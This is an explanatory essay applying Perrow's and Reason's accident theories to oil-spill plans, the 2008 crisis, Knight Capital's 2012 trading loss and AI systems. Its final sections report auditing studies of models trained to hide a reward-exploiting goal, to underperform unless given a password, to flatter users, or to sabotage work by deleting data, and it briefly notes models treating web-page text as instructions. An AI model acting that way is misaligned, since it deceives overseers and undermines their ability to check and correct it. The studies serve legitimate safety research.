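Companies also have to convince regulators and the public that they could cope with a disaster. Lee Clarke, a sociologist who had written with Perrow, used the term "fantasy documents" for emergency plans that reassure people but have no basis in experience. He explained in the University of Chicago Press's *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that the idea came from visiting Valdez, the Alaskan town where the oil pipeline ends, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989. The town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

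The oil industry had a plan, and claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons in two months. In Clarke's breakdown for 4,000 barrels, skimmers would collect 1,000 and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, which is more than 60 per cent of the oil in total. Clarke would have called 20 per cent a success, and he said no response to an open-water spill had achieved even that. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, and applied them to a huge spill.

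Few people seem to have read BP's 2009 plan for the Gulf of Mexico closely. The Associated Press found that it listed walruses among the local wildlife and named as an expert a professor who had died in 2005.

Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book on these plans, credits Clarke with showing that they emerge from conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, local governments, consultants and protest groups, and are not produced by elites alone. He also complains that Clarke never settles whether the plans are merely useless or make accidents more likely. Guillén suspects they make accidents more likely, since people who believe they have an effective plan may become less vigilant.

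Reason could call a plan like this a latent condition, because it leaves a gap where everyone thinks there is a safeguard. He would advise testing the plan and improving it, which works if a better plan is possible. If nobody knows how to recover oil from the open sea, anyone writing an honest plan would have to admit it, and regulators would then have to decide whether to allow the drilling.

### Was the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident?

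Several sociologists treated the financial system of 2008 as an ideal case for Perrow's structural theory. In *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, an essay in the collection *Markets on Trial*, Palmer and Maher (2010) argued that the mortgage business was highly complex and tightly coupled. When an unusually high number of borrowers defaulted, the effects spread through connections that financial elites and officials were ill-equipped to control.

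Perrow rejected this use of his theory in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), a chapter in the same collection. He agreed that the system was complex and tightly coupled, but thought this had only made deception easier and the damage more extensive. He argued that the cause was the behaviour of powerful people who knew they were putting their firms, clients and the public at great risk. He called this "knowing malfeasance" in a passage of the chapter quoted by Econlib, an economics website.

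Perrow later listed the warnings, which had come from risk assessors inside the firms, government agencies, the investor Warren Buffett and thousands of newspaper and magazine articles. Goldman Sachs had bet against the loans it was selling to its own clients. Perrow also blamed a 1999 change in the law that let one firm do both ordinary banking and investment business. The investment side, which was riskier and more profitable, came to dominate the merged firms.

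The warnings show that people could have foreseen the crisis. They are weaker evidence that the executives expected it, since people making a lot of money can ignore a warning they don't believe. Perrow described his own evidence as anecdotal. Econlib's reviewer, who favours free markets, complained that the whole collection lacked empirical evidence, and argued that regulators had welcomed riskier lending because they wanted more people to own homes.

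Power and structure can also combine to cause accidents. *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009* (2010) argues that political and regulatory decisions prepared the ground for a "normal accident". Palmer and Maher also considered wrongdoing, and thought powerful interests would obstruct the simpler financial system they recommended. This seems closer to Perrow's earlier view that elites construct dangerous systems than his own chapter is. Perrow (2010) was milder in the abstract for a talk that April, in *Markets, Information, and the Spreading of Risks*, where he called structural explanations "valuable but incomplete".

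Perrow had also tightened his definition by 2012, when he described a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe. This excludes the 2008 crisis, but it would also exclude Three Mile Island, because by his own account the company running the plant did not try very hard. The summary of his 2011 article used Fukushima to illustrate "normal" accidents, but a year later he called it a management failure, after the plant's owner admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

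### How far up did Reason look?

Reason traced latent conditions mainly to senior decision makers, and explained why they tend to favour production when it conflicts with safety. In 1990 he described "pathological" organisations, which have inadequate safety measures even in normal times. They habitually sacrifice safety to productivity, "often under severe economic pressure", and actively get round safety regulations. He contrasted them with two other types. "Calculative" organisations follow the rules but are still vulnerable to accidents with many causes. "Generative" organisations set unusually high safety targets and are willing to use unconventional methods to meet them.

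Perrow could have used the description of pathological organisations almost unchanged. But in his 1990 paper, Reason says little about where the economic pressure comes from. His chain of causes starts with a system's designers and senior executives, and leaves out the owners who appoint the executives, the competitors those executives fear and the legislators who set the regulator's budget. He mentions regulators only as one of several groups whose decisions can create latent conditions. He also assumes that the organisation will go on producing whatever it produces.

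The omission matters most for Reason's claim that production and safety are compatible in the long run. The claim is plausible when a company pays for its own accidents, because a serious one can ruin it. But the reinsurance company did not bear all the costs of the fires it helped to cause, so its managers could have profited from cutting inspections even with perfect information about safety. Better feedback, Reason's main remedy, would not have changed their incentives.

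Reason's narrower focus has a practical advantage, though. A hospital manager can rewrite a checklist this week but can do little about how the country pays for health care.

### Does power explain accidents or only who suffers from them?

Perrow's political argument is most convincing about who bears the risk. The contractors' workers, the plant's neighbours and the banks' clients faced dangers that other people had chosen and profited from. It is harder to establish whether power also explains why a particular accident happened.

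Perrow himself gave the best reason for doubt when he noted that nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions but no accident. Nearly every company is under some production pressure, so that pressure alone cannot explain why one plant exploded and the next did not. Researchers can use it to explain a difference in accident rates, but only if they compare plants under more and less pressure.

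Perrow compared risky systems by who owns them and who uses them. He thought that European nuclear plants, which are mostly state-run, appeared safer than privately owned ones in America and Japan. But Chernobyl was also a state plant, and its operators were under heavy pressure to keep up production, so public ownership is not enough to ensure safety. He also argued that systems avoid errors better when elites use them, as company directors and members of Congress use airliners. Air travel is very safe, but he also credited its long experience and its good system for collecting information on errors, so we can't tell from this example how much elite use contributes.

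Calling accidents "inevitable" can also serve elites. An executive whose plant has exploded might welcome the claim that no amount of care would have prevented it. Perrow meant that an accident was inevitable if the owners kept running the system as it was, so they are still responsible for deciding to keep it running. Quoting him without that condition excuses owners for running plants that he argued they should close.

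### Known risks in AI companies

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the political argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs). They argue that people knew about the hazards before disasters such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons, and that AI companies are repeating the pattern. They reject the idea that the earlier disasters were freak results of unforeseeable interactions.

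They describe companies that reward staff for releases and growth while the people who review safety have no power to stop a launch. These companies use talk of an "AI race" to justify constant haste. Managers sideline research into harms or send it to the legal and public relations departments. A person assigned to check a system's output can be blamed for failures they had no real means of preventing. Kroll and colleagues add that when a company treats failures as inevitable and unpredictable, it can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody holds it.

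Their evidence is a collection of examples, not all of which involve known risks. One concerns software that selected patients for extra medical care. It used past spending to estimate how ill people were, and because less had been spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, it underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it, though better incentives might have led someone to look harder. A better example of a known risk comes from Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, who testified that the company systematically ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on the mental health of teenage girls.

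Kroll and colleagues also give site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their online services running, as an example of companies restraining themselves. Managers agree in advance on an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds that limit, the company can delay new features until the service is stable again. Executives can often overrule the delay, but the engineers' culture makes this difficult by design.

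The arrangement works largely because an outage costs the company money and damages its reputation. Harm to outsiders may cost it very little, as with the fires in Perrow's reinsurance example. Kroll and colleagues argue that where safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, the restraint has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

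## How does each theory explain Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss?

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, made millions of trades that no customer wanted. In about 45 minutes the firm ran up positions that cost it more than $460 million. Knight bore most of the cost of the accident itself, so its managers had a strong financial reason to prevent it. Conflicts of interest therefore explain less here than in Perrow's reinsurance example, so the case is useful for comparing management and structure as causes.

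The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, published the main official account of the loss, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Release No. 70694), in October 2013. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them.

### One flag with two meanings

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Some of it went through a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the stock exchanges. SMARS might split an order to buy 1,000 shares, for example, into ten orders for 100 each.

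SMARS once had a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that came with each order. A "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but Power Peg on a server with the old code.

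Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the installation.

On 1 August some orders for the new programme arrived before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. Between 8.01 and the opening, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read messages of this kind, and nobody acted on them.

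Once trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. If the servers shared the orders equally, this change raised the proportion of orders mishandled from one in eight to all of them.

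Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. Getting out of these positions caused the loss, which early reports, including INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group*, put at $440 million.

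Knight also paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of what the accident had cost it. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which it adopted in 2010 to require brokers to control the risks of trading directly on the exchanges.

### Reason's reading

The technician's omission is an awkward fit for Reason's definition of an active failure because it did no harm until flagged orders arrived, up to five days later. Removing the good code from seven servers fits better because it did harm immediately. The other weaknesses were in place before the market opened.

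| Latent condition | When it arose | Kind of decision | Would an ordinary check have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Peg code left on live servers | 2003 | Retiring a function without deleting it | Yes, a list of unused code |
| Counter moved without a retest | 2005 | Changing shared code | Yes, a test of Power Peg |
| Old flag given a new meaning | 2012 | Design of the new code | Only if the reviewer knew the old code could still run |
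| No written installation procedure or second check | Undated | Line management | Yes, since other groups at Knight had written procedures |
| No comparison of orders leaving SMARS with those entering it | Undated | Design of the router | Yes, if a review had asked how SMARS could go wrong |
| No firm-wide limit that blocked orders automatically | Undated, but a breach of the rule from 2011 | Senior management and compliance staff | Yes, since the rule required one |
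| A risk monitor with no alerts, which did not display the limits | Undated | Choice of equipment | Yes, a drill under heavy trading |
| Error emails that staff did not usually read | Undated | Design of the warnings | Perhaps, if someone had asked what they were for |
| No guidance on when to disconnect from the market | Undated | Senior management | Yes, an emergency drill |

The SEC did not say who made most of these decisions, so the third column is partly inference. It concluded that either a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the accident. A retest in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer had a working counter.

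jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, by a finance professor, ranks the missing retest in 2005 as the biggest failure and the unchecked installation in 2012 as perhaps the least serious. Reason would probably have agreed, since he expected old decisions to matter more than the last person's slip. The professor is less convincing when he doubts that SMARS needed its own controls. He compares this to asking for a customer's password again at every step of a program. But SMARS created the excess orders itself, after Knight's other systems had made their checks, so only a check on what came out of SMARS could have caught them.

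Knight had received a warning less than a year earlier. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether anything would stop bad orders from a different system for a different reason. This is what Reason meant by tokenism, and Eastern Air Lines responded to its missing O-rings in much the same way.

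Managers did carry out reviews. When the market access rule took effect, compliance staff listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, a method unlikely to reveal a missing control. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 eight senior employees, all of whom believed that the firm complied, gave the chief executive inaccurate feedback by signing statements in support of the annual certificate.

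Reason would also have looked for an early decision by senior managers. According to IT Revolution, a publisher of books on managing technology, Thomas Joyce became chief executive in 2002 and moved Knight towards high-volume automated trading. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an account that draws partly on insiders, describes Power Peg as a tool for manual trading. The change of strategy may therefore be why Knight dropped Power Peg in 2003, though neither source makes the connection. If so, a sensible business decision left behind the code that later ruined the firm, the kind of case that led Reason to write of latent "conditions" instead of "failures".

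### What the list of broken rules leaves out

John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large websites, warned readers not to treat the regulator's order as an explanation. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, published on his blog Kitchen Soap, he argued that a regulator's job is to compare a firm's conduct with the rules, and that a list of what staff failed to do does not show why their actions made sense to them at the time. He also objected to the standard of "reasonably designed" controls because people tend to apply it according to the outcome, so that Knight's controls would count as adequate until the day they failed.

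Allspaw listed questions he would have asked the staff. What made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code? Had people received such emails before, and did they trust them? What suggested that removing the new code would help? He thought it unsurprising that engineers would go back to the last version that had worked.

*The Knight Capital Disaster* offers some possible answers, though its account is second- or third-hand and some details conflict with the official ones, such as ten servers instead of eight. In this version, an operations employee installed the code with a script that copied it to each server in turn. One server was down for maintenance, and the script skipped it and reported success. Staff then tried the new function on a single live server, which happened to have the new code. With one bad server in eight, a test on one randomly chosen server had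 a seven-in-eight chance of missing the fault.

If this account is right, the technician had good reason to think the job was done. A second technician might have read the same success message and agreed. The remedy would then have been to fix the script or check the code on each server. The order does not mention a script. Allspaw's objection therefore matters for prevention as well as for fairness to the staff.

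The hindsight objection matters less for the missing limit on the firm's total exposure. A commenter on the Kitchen Soap article pointed out that the market access rule had required such limits before the accident, so this criticism was not hindsight. Allspaw replied that the rule requires "appropriate" limits, and ten firms would define that in ten different ways. That is true of the size of the limit, but Knight had no firm-wide limit of any size that would block an order.

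Allspaw also wanted an investigation to include the views of the people closest to the work. Cook, who counts staff among a complex system's safeguards, doubted that even this would produce an objective account. He said investigators choose causes that fit their own ideas of how accidents happen and leave out those that nobody can change, such as gravity.

### Perrow's reading

Several small failures had to coincide at Knight, and nobody there seems to have anticipated the combination. Power Peg would have stayed dormant if the new code had used a fresh flag. The reused flag would have been harmless if all eight servers had received the new code. And if someone had repaired the counter, Power Peg would have stopped when each customer's order was complete.

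The staged installation made this harder to see. Knight ran old and new code side by side for several days, a common precaution that lets engineers catch a fault before it reaches every server. The same flag meant different things on different machines during that time, but this did no harm because the new orders had not started, so the trial could not reveal the problem.

Once trading began, staff had poor information about what was happening. Senior people saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to customers' orders. They could not quickly tell where the position came from because the account also held positions from other sources. Knight's main risk monitor showed trades only after they had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Another part of the system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not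 pass this on to SMARS. Even the emails might have misled a reader, since "Power Peg disabled" could suggest that the old function was off.

The attempted repair resembles the operators' decision to cut back the cooling water at Three Mile Island. In both cases, trained people followed a rule that usually works and made things worse because they misunderstood the state of the system. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the engineers had correctly traced the fault to SMARS and wanted to return to a version they trusted. They did not know that this version contained the fault.

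They also had very little time to discuss the problem. Over the 45 minutes, each minute of trading added about $10 million, on average, to the eventual loss. INSEAD Knowledge reported that officials on the New York Stock Exchange floor noticed the unusual trades and warned Knight that it was the source, but nobody stopped the trades in time.

Perrow's definition of a system accident fits these events well, but his later condition that everyone must have tried very hard to be safe does not. An important difference from Three Mile Island is that Knight's staff could have stopped the unwanted trades at any moment by disconnecting SMARS, without first finding the cause. Shutting down the reactor at Three Mile Island did not make it safe, because the core kept producing heat. If Knight's staff had disconnected SMARS sooner, the firm would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought,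 but there would have been far fewer of them.

An automatic limit could have disconnected SMARS. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced limit would have stopped the trading in about a second. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies. The coupling was tight partly because nobody had put the same kind of control on SMARS.

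### Is the accident-prone system the firm or the market?

Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, in *Preventing Crashes*, applied Perrow's theory to the stock market as a whole. American exchanges used to operate independently, but new rules and faster computers had linked them into a single national market. As a result, they argued, a single technical error like Knight's can disrupt large parts of the market within minutes. This explains how far the damage spread better than it explains why Knight missed a server.

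In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) found that automated markets are both complex and tightly coupled. Many firms' programs watch the same list of buy and sell orders and react to one another, sometimes within millionths of a second. Each program may follow simple instructions, but the combined result is often unpredictable. With colleagues, Min and Borch conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, and they did fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London trading firm of about 50 people.

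Knight is their opening example, but their main case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American markets lost about $1 trillion in less than half an hour. A fund had used an automated program to sell futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. Other programs sold in response to the falling price, which pushed it down further. Meanwhile, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data was arriving late, and many firms' programs stopped trading because their data no longer matched. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but it left fewer buyers in a falling market. Officials thought these pauses were not a dominant cause, but later researchers gave them more weight.

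Despite this, Min and Borch recommend that trading firms adopt the practices of high-reliability organisations, partly to avoid collapses like Knight's. Their main example comes from Tyler Capital. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that the firm's network supplier used, although the supplier had deliberately laid them far apart. Tyler's system could still trade from a server in Illinois, but staff in London had only a slower way to monitor it. The head of trading decided this was not good enough and withdrew the firm from the market, although it had lost no money.

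Knight had no such guidance, and a similar rule might have saved it. But Tyler's staff took almost 30 minutes to reach their decision, which Min and Borch admit is slow when Knight was ruined in 45. They conclude that firms need automatic controls as well as good habits. Their evidence that the habits work is also limited. Tyler had gone further than most firms in adopting these practices and agreed to be named, so it probably shows them at their best. Min and Borch did not compare the losses of firms with and without such practices.

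Reason's theory explains Knight's loss better than Perrow's does. Knight's managers could have deleted the old code, checked every server and connected a limit to the router without giving up automated trading. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that checks on orders just before they leave the firm later became universal in the industry, and that some competitors quietly admitted that their practices had been similar to Knight's and that they had been lucky.

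The structure of the market better explains how fast and how far the damage spread. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of all trading and contributed to price moves of over 5 per cent. In 37 of these, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Other investors received better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, and they could not have prevented this by fixing anything in their own firms. Still, the disturbance did not grow into a general crash, so Knight's case is weaker evidence about the market than the Flash Crash is.

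Repairs inside each firm may also make the market less stable. An automatic cut-off would have saved Knight, but if many firms' cut-offs operate at once, buyers disappear when they are most needed. Min and Borch therefore suggest that regulators consider stronger obligations on market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, to keep trading in turbulent periods. Clearfield and colleagues had complained that such a rule makes firms reluctant to stop when they suspect a malfunction. Min and Borch accept that firms would still need to be free to disconnect in some emergencies, but they do not say which.

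## Are AI systems complex, opaque and tightly coupled in the sense that matters?

Knight's engineers misunderstood their software, but a programmer with enough time could have found the old function by reading the code. Nobody can read a large AI model that way, because its developers train it instead of writing instructions for its behaviour. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs score well. Developers can inspect every parameter without learning why the model gives a particular answer. Such a model is opaque in the sense that the people responsible for it cannot adequately understand how it works.

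Perrow considered accidents normal only in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, so opacity alone is not enough. Several researchers have argued that AI systems have both properties or soon will.

### The argument for normal AI accidents

Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that AI systems meet all of Perrow's criteria. Operators cannot observe what happens inside many of these systems and have to infer it from overall behaviour. Systems that trade shares or operate on a battlefield also act faster than people can, so a human supervisor may not be able to stop an error in time. Maas added that designers have other goals besides safety, and that competition pushes them to release systems with too little testing. He thought many AI applications might be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

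Maas also noticed that, with some AI applications, nobody knows what a near miss would look like. This is as much a problem for Reason's theory as for Perrow's, because Reason wanted managers to learn about weaknesses before an accident, and they can't learn from warnings they don't recognise.

He allowed for exceptions. Software that advises courts on sentencing can be badly biased, but courts act on its advice slowly, which gives people time to check it. The same software would be tightly coupled if a prison held or released people based on its output alone.

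In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) propose that an analyst rate a system on Perrow's criteria, coupling and complexity, from 1 to 5, then estimate whether staff could step in before any harm occurs. That depends on how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how much staff can observe, how often they look, and how easily they can correct a fault. The scores are rough because, as Williams and Yampolskiy admit, an interaction that baffles a beginner can seem simple to an experienced operator. They recommend repeating the analysis with different boundaries between the AI and its surroundings.

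Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed the AI of the time on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another. They expected future AI to be both complex and tightly coupled. They also added two features to the analysis. AI is easy to obtain, so it can fail in many places around the world, and it is incomplete, meaning it works only up to a certain level of accuracy. The essay is less reliable on history, since it presents Chernobyl as a confirmation of Perrow's theory, although Perrow blamed that disaster on management.

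Maas and Bianchi and colleagues seem to disagree about coupling mostly because they had different systems in mind. Maas was thinking of trading programs and weapons, while Bianchi and colleagues were thinking of translation software and voice assistants. A later paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the interactions in it. Those interactions differ greatly between a trained model, a product that a company builds around it, and many agents or firms that all use it.

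### Inside a trained model

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and no designer decided what each one should do. The same parameters take part in many tasks, so changing them for one task can alter how the model does others. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that training a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly. Very small changes in the input can also cause errors, and Williams and Yampolskiy mention image classifiers that give the wrong answer after someone alters a single pixel.

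Engineers could inspect older software at more points. Bianchi and colleagues describe how machine translation used to work in separate steps, such as labelling the parts of speech, replacing the words and adding the right endings. Engineers could check the result of each step before it reached the next. A single network now does the whole job without those checkpoints.

All this fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity, but his definition of a system accident fits less well. The definition requires two or more failures, and when a model gives a harmful answer, it is hard to say which part failed. Every parameter has the value that training gave it, and the computer does the arithmetic correctly. Perrow could call the training a faulty design, but then, as with the indicator light at Three Mile Island, almost anything would count as a failure.

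A model's calculation runs in a fixed order, with no pause for a person to intervene. This is tight coupling, but it is harmless on its own, because the result is only text or some other signal until a person or a program acts on it. Developers also have plenty of slack. They can postpone a release, offer a new version to a few customers first, and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. They can run a model on thousands of dangerous cases without hurting anyone, which no reactor owner could do. Much of this slack disappears if they give the model access to outside systems while still training or testing it.

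### In a product built around a model

A company that sells an AI product usually gives the model tools, such as web search or access to a payment system, and a memory of earlier conversations. It may also add filters that block certain requests and monitors that track what the model does.

These additions create connections that nobody planned. The company's instructions, the customer's message, a web page and notes from last week can all reach the model as one stream of text, so the model may treat a sentence on the web page as an instruction. NORAD's false alarm had a similar cause, since test messages and real warnings had the same format. Memory adds another hidden path, through which a mistake in one conversation can affect another days later.

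How tightly coupled the product is depends mostly on what the company lets the model do. Suppose a shop uses the same model in two ways to handle refunds. The ratings below are invented, but the measures come from Williams and Yampolskiy.

| Measure | Model drafts refunds and staff approve them | Model pays refunds itself |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the output takes effect | Hours | Seconds |
| Observability of the model (0–5) | 1 | 1 |
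| Human attention | Staff read every draft | One check a week |
| Ease of correction (0–5) | 5 | 2 |

A model is equally opaque whether or not a shop lets it pay refunds, but letting it do so removes most of the shop's slack. If a fault makes the model pay 60 false refunds an hour at $50 each, a shop that checks refunds once a week will lose about $504,000 between checks. A limit of 100 refunds a day would cut that loss to $35,000 at most, and the shop could set the limit without understanding the fault.

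Other kinds of slack are less dependable. Going back to an earlier version of the software does not recover the money, and at Knight, returning to the old code made matters worse. Human approval works while there are few decisions. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 refunds a day would take one employee more than eight hours. Williams and Yampolskiy also warn that people pay less attention to a system, and understand it less, as it becomes more automated.

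Staff habits can gradually reduce a system's slack without anyone deciding to remove it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) attributes Three Mile Island partly to workarounds that staff had come to treat as standard practice, and presents this explanation as a complement to Perrow's theory. An employee who has approved 5,000 correct refunds may well stop reading them. The product would then be tightly coupled in practice, even though its design still included a human check.

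*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws several remedies from Maas's argument: make AI easier to interpret, keep it out of functions that society depends on, and restrict its autonomy or speed. Only the first requires understanding how a model works internally. The others loosen the coupling, and a company can adopt them today. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of a screen where the user confirms an action before a car's language model carries it out. But companies have a commercial reason to resist such measures, because customers often buy an AI agent for its speed and because it needs no supervision. Perrow expected companies to choose efficiency over slack.

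### Among many agents or firms

Agents built on language models can do more varied things than the trading programs in the Flash Crash of 2010, so the agents can affect one another in more ways. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that in complex systems a small change in the connections between parts can greatly change the overall result.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) separates failures within a group of agents, such as wasted effort, from harm the group does to the outside world, and uses "systemic risk" only for the second. It also proposes a notation for drawing how agents, people and ordinary software interact, on the assumption that similar structures create similar risks. Researchers would still have to show that this assumption holds. If it does, it would weaken Perrow's argument about the number of combinations, because an inspector could recognise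 a dangerous structure without listing every interaction in it.

Many firms also rent the same few models, which makes common-mode failure possible. Suppose 100 firms use 100 unrelated models, and each model has a 1 per cent chance of mishandling an unusual request. On average one firm's model will mishandle it, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in a million. If all 100 firms use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that every firm fails together. Maas recommended using a variety of AI designs for this reason.

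This risk is not new, and it does not require a learned model. Kroll and colleagues mention a badly formatted update to a popular security program that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

A shared model leaves some slack with its provider, which can test a new version on a small share of customers, limit each customer's requests, or quickly restore the old version for everyone. But if the provider withdraws the model, every customer system without a substitute will stop working. When the agents come from different companies, nobody can approve their joint behaviour or slow them all down.

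Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that in high-risk uses the AI and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organisation. That is a reasonable demand of one hospital or power company, but Bianchi and colleagues doubted that everyone who can obtain a model could meet it. Research on high-reliability organisations supports their doubt, since its best examples are a few unusually disciplined groups.

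### Is AI really so hard to assess?

Kroll and colleagues reject much of this pessimism. They consider AI systems "not so novel nor resistant to assessment", provided that people assess the whole system, including the organisation that runs it. A technology can behave surprisingly and still be open to analysis. On one space shuttle mission, a crack turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control modules then interpreted the same sensors differently. Engineers have ways of dealing with hardware that behaves strangely, and Kroll and colleagues see no reason to start from scratch for AI.

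They also argue that software should be easier to trace than most engineered things, because programmers' tools automatically record every version. But the reasons for changing requirements or accepting risks usually go unrecorded. Their main precedent is site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running even though they are complex and constantly changing. Some operators deliberately cause small failures to see whether the service recovers.

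This precedent is a good reason to think that opaque systems can be usefully assessed. An auditor can find out whether a model can pay refunds without approval, and who can switch it off, without understanding how the model works. But the precedent is weaker for the model itself. Engineers learn quickly that a website is down, whereas a harmful answer can look like any other. A complete record of versions will show who changed the training data and when, but not how the change affected the model's behaviour in situations that nobody tested.

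Kroll and colleagues accept part of this. They write that treating a large model as a single component only hides the many parts and human choices inside it, and that good benchmark results do not make a system safe. They are also sceptical of model-only audits, which they regard as unvalidated rituals.

### Can auditors find a hidden fault?

AI researchers have tested something close to Reason's claim that people can find latent conditions with enough access and knowledge. One team trains a fault into a model, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. Unlike accident investigators, they cannot rely on hindsight.

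Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these games in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this objective when asked about it. Three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed could only send messages to the model, while the others could also examine its parameters and training data. This result supports Reason's condition about access.

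Human investigators are expensive, so Anthropic then built an automated one. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in July 2025, reports that it solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to stick with an early theory. Combining the findings of many automated investigators raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, widened the test to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered the user, some slightly favoured Russia's interests, and some cheated on programming tests. The researchers trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator, using a fairly small AI model, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

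The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using conversation alone. With the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58 per cent. The average across all tools was 22.2 per cent on the hardest targets, which had learned their behaviour from examples and had received the stronger training against confession. Tools for looking inside the model helped with some targets but did worse than the best methods that used only its outputs.

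An auditor could repeat the search, but this would help less than if the runs were independent, because some behaviours are hard to find every time. With an independent 22.2 per cent chance of success on each run, five runs would have a 71 per cent chance of at least one success. Five runs also produce 50 guesses, and outside a game nobody can look up which one is right.

The main difficulty was often interpreting the evidence rather than getting access to it. In one case, a tool gave the investigator summaries that plainly described the model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The investigator took this for flattery and missed the planted behaviour. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly had a good deal of correct information but the wrong explanation for it.

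Human auditors can do badly too. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could recognise a model that deliberately underperforms on tests. Developers use such tests to decide how many safeguards a model needs. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password, and three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. Three or four auditors then spent a total of 160 working hours examining the models. They caught one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly judged all three honest models to be underperforming.

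The auditors then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They judged two out of five correctly, when tossing a coin would give two and a half on average. The experiment had too few models, and only one team of auditors, to establish a general success rate. However, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it did not reliably reveal which ones had been underperforming. In this case the auditors could repair a fault more easily than they could find it, a possibility that Reason's account largely leaves out.

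Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide. In January 2026 Anthropic gave a person and an automated investigator five models, three of which sabotaged work by deleting data or breaking code. They found all three and did not accuse the other two. The audit was a lighter version of the one Anthropic runs before releasing a model, so it shows that the procedure works in basic cases.

### What planted faults leave out

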